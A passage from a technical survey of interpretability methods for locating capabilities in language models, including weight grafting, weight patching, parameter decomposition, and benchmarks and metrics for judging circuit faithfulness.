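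*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* addresses that problem during training by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The resulting circuits are much easier to read, but sparser weights make the model less capable. The method also requires training a new model, so it can't directly locate a capability in an existing one such as Llama.

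## Finding groups of weights

Fine-tuning, editing and permanent removal change a model's weights, but ablating or patching activations shows only which components matter while the model runs. A component can matter because its own weights produce the relevant information, or because it passes on or amplifies information from earlier weights.

A network with two components in a row shows the difference. The early component multiplies the input x by w₁, and the late component multiplies the result by w₂. In the original model, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 3. Fine-tuning changes w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ alone. For x = 1, the original model outputs 0 and the fine-tuned model outputs 6. An experimenter now runs the original model and copies in one item at a time from the fine-tuned one:

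| Copied into the original model | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Early component's activation | 6 |
| Late component's activation | 6 |
| Early component's weight | 6 |
| Late component's weight | 0 |

Patching activations gives both components a perfect score, although fine-tuning changed only the early one. The late component still matters, since setting w₂ to zero would break the fine-tuned model, but it was already there before fine-tuning. Saying where a capability is stored therefore requires a point of comparison, which here is the original model.

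Scoring weights by their gradients doesn't solve the problem. In the fine-tuned model, the output changes by 3 for each unit of change in w₁ and by 2 for each unit in w₂, so both weights look important. *Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability* (Wiest, Ariq and Chowdhury, 2026) estimates this sensitivity separately for each input in vision, forecasting and protein models. Its scores predict which groups of weights would change the output most if disturbed, but they don't identify where training put a skill.

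### Learned masks

Zeroing the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time would take far too long, so researchers often train a mask that marks which weights to keep. According to Hanna and colleagues, masks began as a way to make models smaller and faster, and researchers later used them to look for the parts of a model that handle a particular language or body of knowledge. A typical procedure has four steps:

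1. Freeze the model's weights and attach a gate to each one. The gate is mᵢ = σ(sᵢ), where sᵢ is a trainable number and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model then uses mᵢ × wᵢ in place of wᵢ.
2. Train the numbers sᵢ on examples of the capability to minimise: task loss + λ × Σ mᵢ.
3. Round each gate to 1 if it is above a threshold, such as 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.
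4. Test the rounded model on examples that played no part in the training.

The penalty adds λ to the total loss for every open gate. If λ is 0.001, keeping a gate open reduces the total loss when the gate lowers the task loss by 0.003, but increases the total when it lowers the task loss by only 0.0004. A larger λ therefore gives a smaller selection. Researchers can also attach gates to neurons, which requires far fewer gates. The fourth step is necessary because a mask with many half-open gates can work well during training and fail after rounding.

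A mask that passes this test may still be a poor guide to how the full model works. Suppose three weights add 4, −4 and 1 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, so the full model's difference is 1. A mask that keeps only the first weight has a difference of 4. It outperforms the full model because it removes the −4 weight, which normally cancels the first. Training the mask has therefore created a working subnetwork that the full model never uses in that form.

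A mask can also match the model's performance while leaving out active weights. A mask that keeps only the third weight still has a difference of 1, but it omits two weights that are active on every prompt and cancel each other out.

One useful control is to train a mask the same way on a model that lacks the capability, such as one with shuffled weights. If that mask works nearly as well, mask training is creating the capability rather than finding it. Another control is to remove the selected weights from the full model and see whether the capability disappears.

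Masks also share the weakness of zero ablation. Hanna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no equivalent of activation patching for weights. Grafting, introduced in 2023, comes close because it replaces weights with values from another working model.

### Grafting fine-tuned weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, on 13 language tasks, such as classifying film reviews. They then looked for a small set of the changed weights that would give the original model most of the new skill:

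graft = original weights + mask × (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

The graft uses a weight's fine-tuned value where the mask is 1 and its original value where the mask is 0. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the graft uses either 0.53 or 0.50, never zero.

They started the mask with the 0.001 per cent of weights (about 850) that had changed most during fine-tuning. They then trained it for 100 steps to add or drop weights, limiting the final mask to 0.01 per cent, or fewer than 8,500 weights. These percentages imply a total of about 85 million weights, which presumably excludes the word embeddings.

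The table gives accuracy on four of the tasks, using the larger of two training-set sizes. "Share of gain" counts only accuracy above the level expected from guessing, which is 50 per cent for tasks with two possible answers and 33 per cent for MNLI, which has three.

| Task | Fine-tuned | Graft | Share of accuracy | Share of gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 100% | 100% |
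| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 96% | 91% |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 81.8 | 78.0 | 95% | 92% |
| RTE (the same, with two answers) | 80.0 | 77.7 | 97% | 92% |

Panigrahi and colleagues report that grafts recovered over 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy. This holds for every task at this training-set size, but three tasks fell to 93 or 94 per cent at the smaller size. The recovery is a little lower if we count only accuracy above guessing. It could be lower still if we count only the accuracy that fine-tuning added, because the original model may already do better than guessing when given a suitable prompt.

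The recovery is impressive for so few weights, but they don't contain the whole skill. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the unselected weights to zero instead of their values from before fine-tuning, the model failed even with a mask that kept 90 per cent of the weights. A graft for film reviews locates the change that fine-tuning made, and it relies on what the original model had already learned about English.

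How concentrated that change is, and so how easy the skill is to localise, depends on the training method. These results come from models trained with stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. With AdamW, a very common optimiser for language models, small grafts no longer worked well. AdamW rescales its steps, so on the first step a weight with a gradient of 0.001 moves about as far as one with a gradient of 1. This probably spreads the change over many more weights. Adding an L1 penalty on how far the weights moved made small grafts work again.

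Grafting can also distinguish the weights where fine-tuning puts a skill from other weights that could have held it. BitFit, which trains only a model's biases (the constants added to its weighted sums), reached 87.8 per cent on QNLI, almost as good as full fine-tuning. But copying only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model recovered little of the skill, so full fine-tuning had put most of it in other weights.

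The weight changes left out of the graft seem to have made the fine-tuned model overconfident. On QNLI, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 10.2 points after fine-tuning but only 1.0 in the graft. Grafting tests whether the selected weights are sufficient. Testing whether they are also necessary would mean resetting them to their original values in the fine-tuned model.

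When one model learned several tasks together, the weights selected for different tasks hardly overlapped, though similar tasks shared more of them. Grafting the weights for some of the tasks helped only with those tasks and related ones. This is better evidence that the weights are task-specific than a comparison with random weights, although all the tasks are fairly simple classification tasks.

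### Weight patching and instruction following

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to open-ended text. For Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B, they copied the weights of one component at a time from the instruction-tuned version into the base version. For an MLP neuron, they copied both input vectors and the output vector. For an attention head, they copied the query and output weights but not the key and value weights, which several heads share in newer Llama models.

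The tasks came from IFEval, a set of instructions that software can check, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas. Copying a single component rarely changes a whole answer, so Sun and colleagues used a signal inside the model instead:

1. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream. This gives a direction associated with, say, writing in capitals.
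2. They added this direction to the base model at different layers and chose the layer where it worked best at making the model follow the instruction. These were middle to late layers, such as layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model.
3. They measured how far copying a component's weights moved the base model's residual stream towards the direction at that layer.

The score is

score = (similarity after copying − similarity in base model) / (similarity in tuned model − similarity in base model)

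If the similarity is 0.20 in the base model, 0.70 in the tuned model and 0.25 after the copy, the component's score is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10 per cent. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also patched each component's activation from the tuned model into the base model, using the same prompts and score.

The two methods' top-ranked components overlapped little. For writing in capitals in the 3B model, activation patching picked out attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching ranked neurons in early layers higher. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered more. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons carry much of what instruction tuning added, that middle heads gather and pass on the resulting signal, and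 that later neurons turn it into text.

To connect the two maps, they took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and traced the 200 earlier neurons whose changed weights had the most influence on each head's input. They then checked how many of these neurons weight patching had also selected. The first two columns of figures give this overlap, averaged over six instructions:

| Model | Overlap for best-matching head | Average overlap for 20 heads | Estimate and exact test agree on top 20 heads | Estimate and exact test agree on top 1,000 neurons |
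|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2% | 35.3% | 66.0% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 34.2% | 67.5% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 36.5% | 66.0% | 49.0% |

If both lists contain 200 neurons, random lists in the 3B model would overlap by about 0.1 per cent, so the match is far better than chance. But some of the overlap comes from the similarity between the methods. The tracing multiplies each weight's change by a gradient that points towards the same target direction, and the estimated version of weight patching does nearly the same.

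The last two columns concern that estimate. In the 8B model, testing every neuron exactly took five and a half days, while the estimate, which multiplies each weight's change by its gradient and adds up the results, took five seconds. But in the two larger models, the estimate missed about half of the 1,000 neurons that the exact test ranked highest, so a neuron map based on the estimate alone is only a rough guide at that scale.

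Weight patching might also favour neurons over heads, because instruction tuning changed the MLP weights more than the attention weights on average, and the copied part of each head did not include the value weights.

Copying one component at a time can also undervalue weights that changed together. In the two-component network, suppose fine-tuning raises w₁ from 0.5 to 2 and w₂ from 1 to 3, so the output rises from 0.5 to 6. Copying only w₁ raises the output to 2 and achieves 27 per cent of the increase. Copying only w₂ raises it to 1.5 and achieves 18 per cent. Copying both achieves the whole increase, but their separate scores add up to only 45 per cent. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in the early neurons, where ablating a modest number caused a sudden collapse that no single neuron explained.

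Tests on the models' answers give weight patching some support. When the researchers restored the top 5 per cent of heads and neurons in the base model, the sets chosen by weight patching recovered more instruction following than those chosen by activation patching. Restoring 2,000 early neurons selected for one instruction also tended to help most with that instruction.

They then used the scores to merge models fine-tuned for different skills, giving each component more weight from the model in which it scored higher. A merged code and instruction model averaged 37.8 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 34.1 for plain averaging and 34.5 for the best older method. For code and maths, two older methods did slightly better. A merge with the scores shuffled among components would help show whether the gains came from the locations themselves.

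The main limitation is that a weight identical in both paired models scores zero however important it is, so the method can't locate arithmetic that both models learned in pretraining. Sun and colleagues also studied only six kinds of instruction, because the directions for the others were too weak to use.

### Splitting one model's weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into components and needs no second model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three aims for the components: they should add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

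The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, also dates from 2025. Each of its components is as large as the whole model, so splitting Llama 3.1 8B into 1,000 components would require storing 8 trillion numbers. For each input, the method keeps the k components with the highest gradient-based scores, and the researcher has to choose k in advance. Even in toy models, it found the known mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings.

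The stochastic version uses much smaller pieces called rank-one matrices. Each piece is defined by two lists of numbers, **v** for what it reads and **u** for what it writes. For an input **x**, the piece outputs (**v** · **x**) × **u**. If **v** = (1, 0) and **u** = (2, 3), the input (4, 5) gives 4 × (2, 3) = (8, 12). The output matrix of an MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B is a sum of 14,336 such pieces, one per neuron. Parameter decomposition can instead use pieces that each combine many neurons, which would suit a feature spread over several neurons.

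For every input, a small network predicts each piece's importance g, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies the piece by g + (1 − g) × r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. The pieces and the importance predictions train together to minimise

loss = mismatch with the original weights + β₁ × change in output + β₂ × change in output with one layer masked at a time + β₃ × Σ gᵖ

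The researcher chooses the β values and p. The last term pushes every importance towards zero, and the two output terms push it back up for pieces the model needs.

Shrinking the pieces by random amounts avoids the cancellation problem with masks. In the example with contributions of 4, −4 and 1, deleting the first two leaves the logit difference at 1, so they look unnecessary. Multiplying them by random factors of 0.3 and 0.8 instead changes the difference to 1.2 − 3.2 + 1 = −1, so both count as important during training.

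Bushnaq and colleagues tested the stochastic version only on toy models with known mechanisms, which it recovered. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) scaled the approach up to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Its version, VPD, adds adversarial masks, which are found by using gradients to search for the most damaging way to shrink the supposedly unimportant pieces. In the example, the most damaging factors would be 0 and 1, which give a difference of −3. VPD also penalises pieces that the model needs on many inputs, to discourage one piece from doing several unrelated jobs.

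VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token position. The next table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training |
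|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, intact | 2.72 | 82% |
| All pieces, with unimportant ones randomly shrunk | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the pieces marked as important gives a model no better than the original was after 12 per cent of its training, so those pieces leave out much of what the original learned. The two models' losses are close, but late in training even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of computation.

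The decomposition also fails under a longer adversarial search. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks and 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but it is still unclear how much robustness is enough to call a piece unimportant.

The pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads, which is some evidence that a single head is too narrow a unit for some computations and too broad for others. The size of a selection is also hard to compare. The 205 pieces are defined by between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, equivalent to 1 to 3 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings, but one piece of an MLP matrix, defined by 3,840 numbers, can alter all 2.4 million weights in that matrix.

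*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) points out that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions. Its method, ASPD, narrows the choice by tying each piece to a feature that the model represents in its activations. ASPD also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, which gives a more direct training signal in a deep model than the model's final output does.

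ASPD and VPD were compared on one matrix in each of three models. In the odd-one-out test, a language model saw five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. The editing test measured how much a chosen feature changed, compared with all other features, when the pieces linked to it were removed. A score of 1 means the edit was no more precise than removing random pieces.

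| Model | Odd one out, ASPD | Odd one out, VPD | Editing, ASPD | Editing, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

ASPD clearly produces more readable pieces in these tests, but it drops two attractive features of parameter decomposition. Its objective doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original matrix, and it doesn't test whether unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that the VPD terms for these two features had mixed or negative effects on their scores, but those scores measure how readable and editable the pieces are, not whether the model's computation divides that way.

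The Qwen result also covers only one of the 8B model's many matrices. GPT-2 small was the only model that Cao and colleagues decomposed throughout. They split its 72 matrices into 442,368 pieces, some of which matched known steps in the circuit for identifying indirect objects. Removing one query piece and one key piece from a head that steers attention away from the repeated name largely suppressed that attention pattern, so the method can trace a head's role to part of its weights.

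To locate arithmetic or coding this way, a researcher would still have to decompose the whole model, find the pieces that matter across many problems, and remove them to see what else breaks. The behaviours studied so far are much narrower, such as choosing "his" or "her" and closing brackets in the VPD model.

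## How accuracy is measured

Every method described so far selects a set of neurons, heads, edges or weights that supposedly carries out a capability. Nobody knows the correct set for an ordinary language model, so researchers have to test the selected one indirectly. They do this by removing it from the model, by running it with everything else ablated, and by checking whether removing it damages other abilities.

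### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define a score for each of these tests. They apply the scores to logit differences and attention heads, but the formulas work equally well for accuracy and for other components:

necessity = (full − removed) / (full − empty)

sufficiency = (alone − empty) / (full − empty)

specificity = necessity on the target task − average necessity on other tasks

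"Full" is the intact model's accuracy, and "removed" is its accuracy without the selection. "Alone" is its accuracy with every candidate component outside the selection ablated, and "empty" is its accuracy with all the candidates ablated. In the specificity formula, necessity on the target task is capped at 1. Negative necessity on another task counts as 0, so an improvement on one task can't offset damage to another.

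Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on an arithmetic test and 20 per cent with all candidates ablated. On a control test, the figures are 70 and 30. Three methods then produce these invented results:

| Method | Arithmetic, selection removed | Arithmetic, selection alone | Control, selection removed | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 74 | 77 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
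| Q | 20 | 23 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| R | 32 | 35 | 68 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

P's selection can do arithmetic alone, but removing it barely affects the model's arithmetic. Removing Q's selection severely impairs arithmetic, but it impairs the control task almost as much. R's selection is the best one to remove to disable arithmetic, but it is a poor explanation of how the model does arithmetic because it can do little without other components. If each paper reported only its best column, all three methods would look successful.

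The scores also depend on which components were candidates. When the candidates are attention heads, a necessity of 1 means that removing the selected heads did as much damage as patching every head. The MLP blocks still work, so the model may not have lost the skill completely. Specificity also depends on the choice of control tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used three or four per model, such as subject-verb agreement and repeating a sequence, so damage to general knowledge could go unnoticed.

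### Backups and general damage

Redundancy can make an important component look unnecessary. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 2.5 only when the first is removed. Removing the first head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. If the experimenter holds the backup at its normal output, removing the first head lowers the logit difference by 3.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of heads in the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects in two ways. In the ordinary test, the main name-mover heads had an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, so the backups looked more important. When they averaged the effects over tests that held various later heads at their normal outputs, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

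It is less clear that correcting for backups improves the selection of heads. The researchers built a search method, JuntaLearner, that patches whole sets of heads at once and can also hold later heads fixed. Over 15 combinations of model and task, its default version averaged 0.65 for necessity, 0.59 for sufficiency and 0.48 for specificity, compared with 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47 for patching heads one at a time. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The direction of each head's effect mattered more. Ranking the one-at-a-time results by absolute size, which ignores direction, reduced the scores to 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40.

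General damage causes the opposite error, as with keystone neurons and universal heads. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons, out of 1.1 billion by the paper's count, in a model with 72 billion weights raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by up to 20 orders of magnitude. A selection that included those three neurons would have a necessity close to 1 for arithmetic, coding or any other capability.

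A milder version appeared when Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested EAP-IG, the gradient method for scoring edges, on the heads of Qwen3-1.7B. The heads it ranked highest matched the strongest methods on necessity for four of five tasks. But specificity was negative for three tasks, meaning that removing the heads damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target task. Many of these heads ranked highly for several tasks.

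### Faithfulness curves

A larger selection will usually recover more of the model's behaviour, so a single sufficiency score says little without its budget. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore test a whole series of circuits for their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The budgets are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the model's edges. At each budget they compute

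faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and of the answer to a counterfactual prompt. This is the sufficiency formula with m in place of accuracy. The benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the counterfactual prompt, so the empty circuit tends to prefer the other answer. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for a circuit, that circuit's faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

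The benchmark plots faithfulness against budget and summarises the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. A circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does scores better on CPR but worse on CMD.

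Both areas use a linear scale for budget, so half of each score comes from circuits with 50 to 100 per cent of the edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at budgets up to 1 per cent and everything from 2 per cent would have an almost perfect CMD of 0.014. Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced the circuit recognition score (CRS) to give small circuits more weight. It averages faithfulness over a logarithmic budget scale and counts any value above 1 as 1.

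With only four budgets, three invented curves compare as follows:

| Curve | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good from the start | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Late but accurate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Late and overshooting | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

A different method scores best on each of the three metrics, and the one that works with 1 per cent of the model's edges scores best only on CRS. CRS is arguably the most useful metric for locating a capability, because a circuit with half of the model's edges barely narrows down where the capability is.

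### What the benchmark found

Mueller and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions from ARC, which has an easy and a challenging set. Each method is used to find circuits on training data, and its final score comes from a private test set. For indirect objects, the private set also contains names that are not in the public data.

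The next table gives some of the CMD scores. Its last column comes from a model trained to contain a known circuit, and higher values in that column are better.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Challenging science, Llama | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
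| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask on edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |
| EAP for whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| EAP-IG for whole nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended inputs first on average, with plain EAP, the other version of EAP-IG and the learned mask close behind. Patching every edge did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, even though it measures each edge's effect exactly, while EAP only estimates it. The researchers ran patching on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each edge separately, so it can miss effects that appear only when several edges are missing.

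The poor scores for whole nodes result partly from the counting rule. When a node is chosen, all its outgoing edges count against the budget. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 145 outgoing edges, about 1.25 per cent of the total, while a head in the last layer has two. A circuit made of whole nodes therefore can't include any first-layer heads at budgets of 1 per cent or less. This makes the scores of node methods hard to compare with those of edge methods, but it doesn't mean that a researcher who wants to find heads should avoid node methods.

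### Neurons against learned features

The benchmark's other track tests proposals about where a model stores one step of a calculation. For example, a researcher might propose that certain features hold the carried 1 in 17 + 25 = 42. The experimenter copies the values of those features from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into the run on 17 + 25. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the model gives the predicted answer.

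Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of describing the same activations. They trained masks to choose among the activations' ordinary dimensions and among features from sparse autoencoders. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns new directions, using the proposed calculation as a guide. These are averages over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B:

| What the features should hold | DAS | Ordinary dimensions | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
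|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Carried 1 in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |

DAS had an advantage because it was trained on the variable it was meant to find. The comparison between ordinary dimensions and autoencoder features is fairer, and the autoencoder features did no better, although autoencoders are designed to produce more meaningful units. Mueller and colleagues call the ordinary dimensions "neurons", but for most tasks they are dimensions of the residual stream, so the results don't show that MLP neurons are better than learned features. Every method scores low on carrying, perhaps because the model doesn't add by carrying digits.

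### The 2025 shared task and later entries

In a shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop, three teams submitted eight new circuit-finding methods to the benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, this gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, while CMD was 0.03 for both.

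Another team resampled the training data and discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples. Its CMD scores were mostly as good as EAP-IG's or slightly better, but it did worse on the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 to EAP-IG's 0.14. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won and that the best one depends on the metric. The teams left many combinations of model and task untested.

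In the other track, one team trained DAS with added nonlinear functions. The average score for locating where Llama 3.1 8B represents a city's country rose from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can find features that the model itself doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can learn a task instead of reading the answer from the activations. The team's simpler method did about as well as its more flexible one, which is slightly reassuring, though both were nonlinear.

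In 2026 a method called MAttr took first place for circuits with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr, described in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns one ranking of components for all budgets. At each training step it draws a random budget, keeps the highest-ranked components within it, and moves the others towards their counterfactual activations. It then adjusts the ranking to increase the logit difference.

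This procedure lets the logit difference grow far beyond the full model's. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the whole-node circuits that MAttr's developers had released. Their results imply an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner's circuits and roughly 0.7 for random edges in the original benchmark. So MAttr's circuits favour the right answer very strongly but don't behave much like the full model.

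Overshooting doesn't fully explain MAttr's lead. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives little weight to small circuits, and they also report "compactness", which averages over budgets on a logarithmic scale and counts only how often a circuit favours the right answer. On this measure, MAttr was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component. It seems to be good at finding small circuits that answer correctly, which is a different goal from finding circuits that reproduce the model.

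### Models with a known answer

All these tests judge a selection by behaviour. Researchers can check the location directly if they put the behaviour there themselves, which is called planting a ground truth. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises two benchmarks for memorised text that Chang and colleagues built in 2024.

In the injection benchmark, INJ, the experimenter trains a model to memorise a new text while changing only a small, chosen set of weights, then tests how well a localisation method identifies those weights. Suppose the experimenter trains the weights of 100 neurons out of 10,000, and the method's top 100 neurons include 60 of them. The method's recall is 60 per cent, compared with an average of 1 per cent for a random selection of 100 neurons.

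A method can score low even when it finds weights that matter to the behaviour. To produce the injected text, the model also uses weights that the experimenter didn't change, and some of these may be essential. If a method selects them, the benchmark counts them as mistakes.

The deletion benchmark, DEL, uses text that the model memorised in ordinary training, so the neurons that store it are not known in advance. The experimenter removes the neurons that a method has located and checks whether the model can still recite the text. Removing them often damaged the model's memory of other texts too. If accuracy fell from 100 to 30 per cent on the target text and to 60 per cent on other memorised texts, with zero as the baseline, specificity would be only 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The located neurons might then support recitation in general as much as they support recitation of the target text.

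*Memorization Sinks* (2025), which aims to isolate memorised text during training, reran two of the methods from these benchmarks for comparison, integrated gradients and Hard Concrete (which trains a mask). Both runs removed the same proportion of neurons from every layer, following Chang and colleagues. This rule could understate how well a method works. If a text depended on 100 neurons in a single layer of 1,000, removing the top 1 per cent of each layer would delete at most ten of them.

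The paper also used five texts to choose the Hard Concrete settings that gave the model the lowest loss on validation data after the removal. This favours settings that do little general damage, though not necessarily those that make the model forget the most. A model that kept memorised text in designated neurons would be a useful test for localisation methods, but the experimenter would first have to confirm that the text was not also stored elsewhere.

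InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, plants known circuits in models. Inspired by it, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to identify indirect objects using a known circuit. The last column of the benchmark table gives each method's AUROC on this model, which is the chance that the method ranks a random edge in the planted circuit above a random edge outside it. The best method, EAP-IG with blended activations, scored 0.81.

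When the circuit is small, a method can have a fairly high AUROC even if its selection is useless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 edges belong to the circuit, and a method ranks all 100 just below the top fifth of the other edges. Its AUROC is 0.80, but its first 1,980 choices are all wrong. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which trains a network on models with known circuits to locate circuits in new ones, also reports average precision, which would be low in this example.

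The main drawback of planted circuits is that they are simple and designed by hand. A method could locate them accurately and still do poorly on a capability that an ordinary model has learned in a less orderly way.

### How the test affects the score

A circuit's score can also change when only the test changes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* finds that existing scores are very sensitive to apparently minor details of the ablation. It argues that the choice of ablation partly determines the task the circuit must perform.

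The task of identifying an indirect object shows why. If the experimenter replaces activations outside the circuit with those from a prompt that swaps the roles of Mary and John, the outside components still carry the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to select between the two names. If the replacement prompt has a random name in place of Mary, the circuit has to score Mary above that name, which is a different task. If the experimenter sets the outside activations to zero, the circuit also has to supply the information that a name should come next.

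The choice of ablation can change a circuit's faithfulness score even when the circuit's output stays the same. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model and 3 for the circuit. If zero ablation gives the empty circuit a logit difference of 0, the faithfulness is 3/4, or 75 per cent. If counterfactual ablation gives it a difference of −4, the faithfulness is 7/8, or 88 per cent.

In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, the ablation used to find a circuit had a large effect on the results. On indirect objects in GPT-2, EAP had a better CMD with counterfactual activations (0.03) than with averages (0.29). But the benchmark also uses counterfactual activations to test the circuits, which favors the version that found its circuit with them. On the model with a planted circuit, the version with averages did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.73. One model isn't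 enough to show which ablation is better, but this result suggests that the large gap in CMD comes partly from using the same ablation to find and test the circuit.

The way a researcher averages over prompts also affects the result. Suppose the empty circuit scores 0 on two prompts, the full model scores 4 and 0.5, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the full model's gives 4 / 4.5, or 89 per cent. Averaging the two ratios, 0.75 and 2, gives 138 per cent, because the full model was nearly undecided on the second prompt and dividing by its small score produces a large ratio. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio of averages, whereas Arora and colleagues write it as an average of ratios.

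Finally, the score depends on whether the circuit consists of nodes or edges. In the small network from the section on circuits, one component doubles its input, the next triples its input, and the full output for an input of 1 is 12. A node circuit that keeps both components also keeps all their connections, so it outputs 12 and its faithfulness is 100 per cent. An edge circuit with the same components can keep only the chain from the input through both components to the output. It outputs 3 × 2 = 6, or 50 per cent, because it leaves out the routes that bypass one or both components.

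### Edits and fine-tuning as evidence

Some researchers test a location by editing or fine-tuning it and checking whether the behaviour changes. But changing other sites may work just as well, as Hase and colleagues found for facts.

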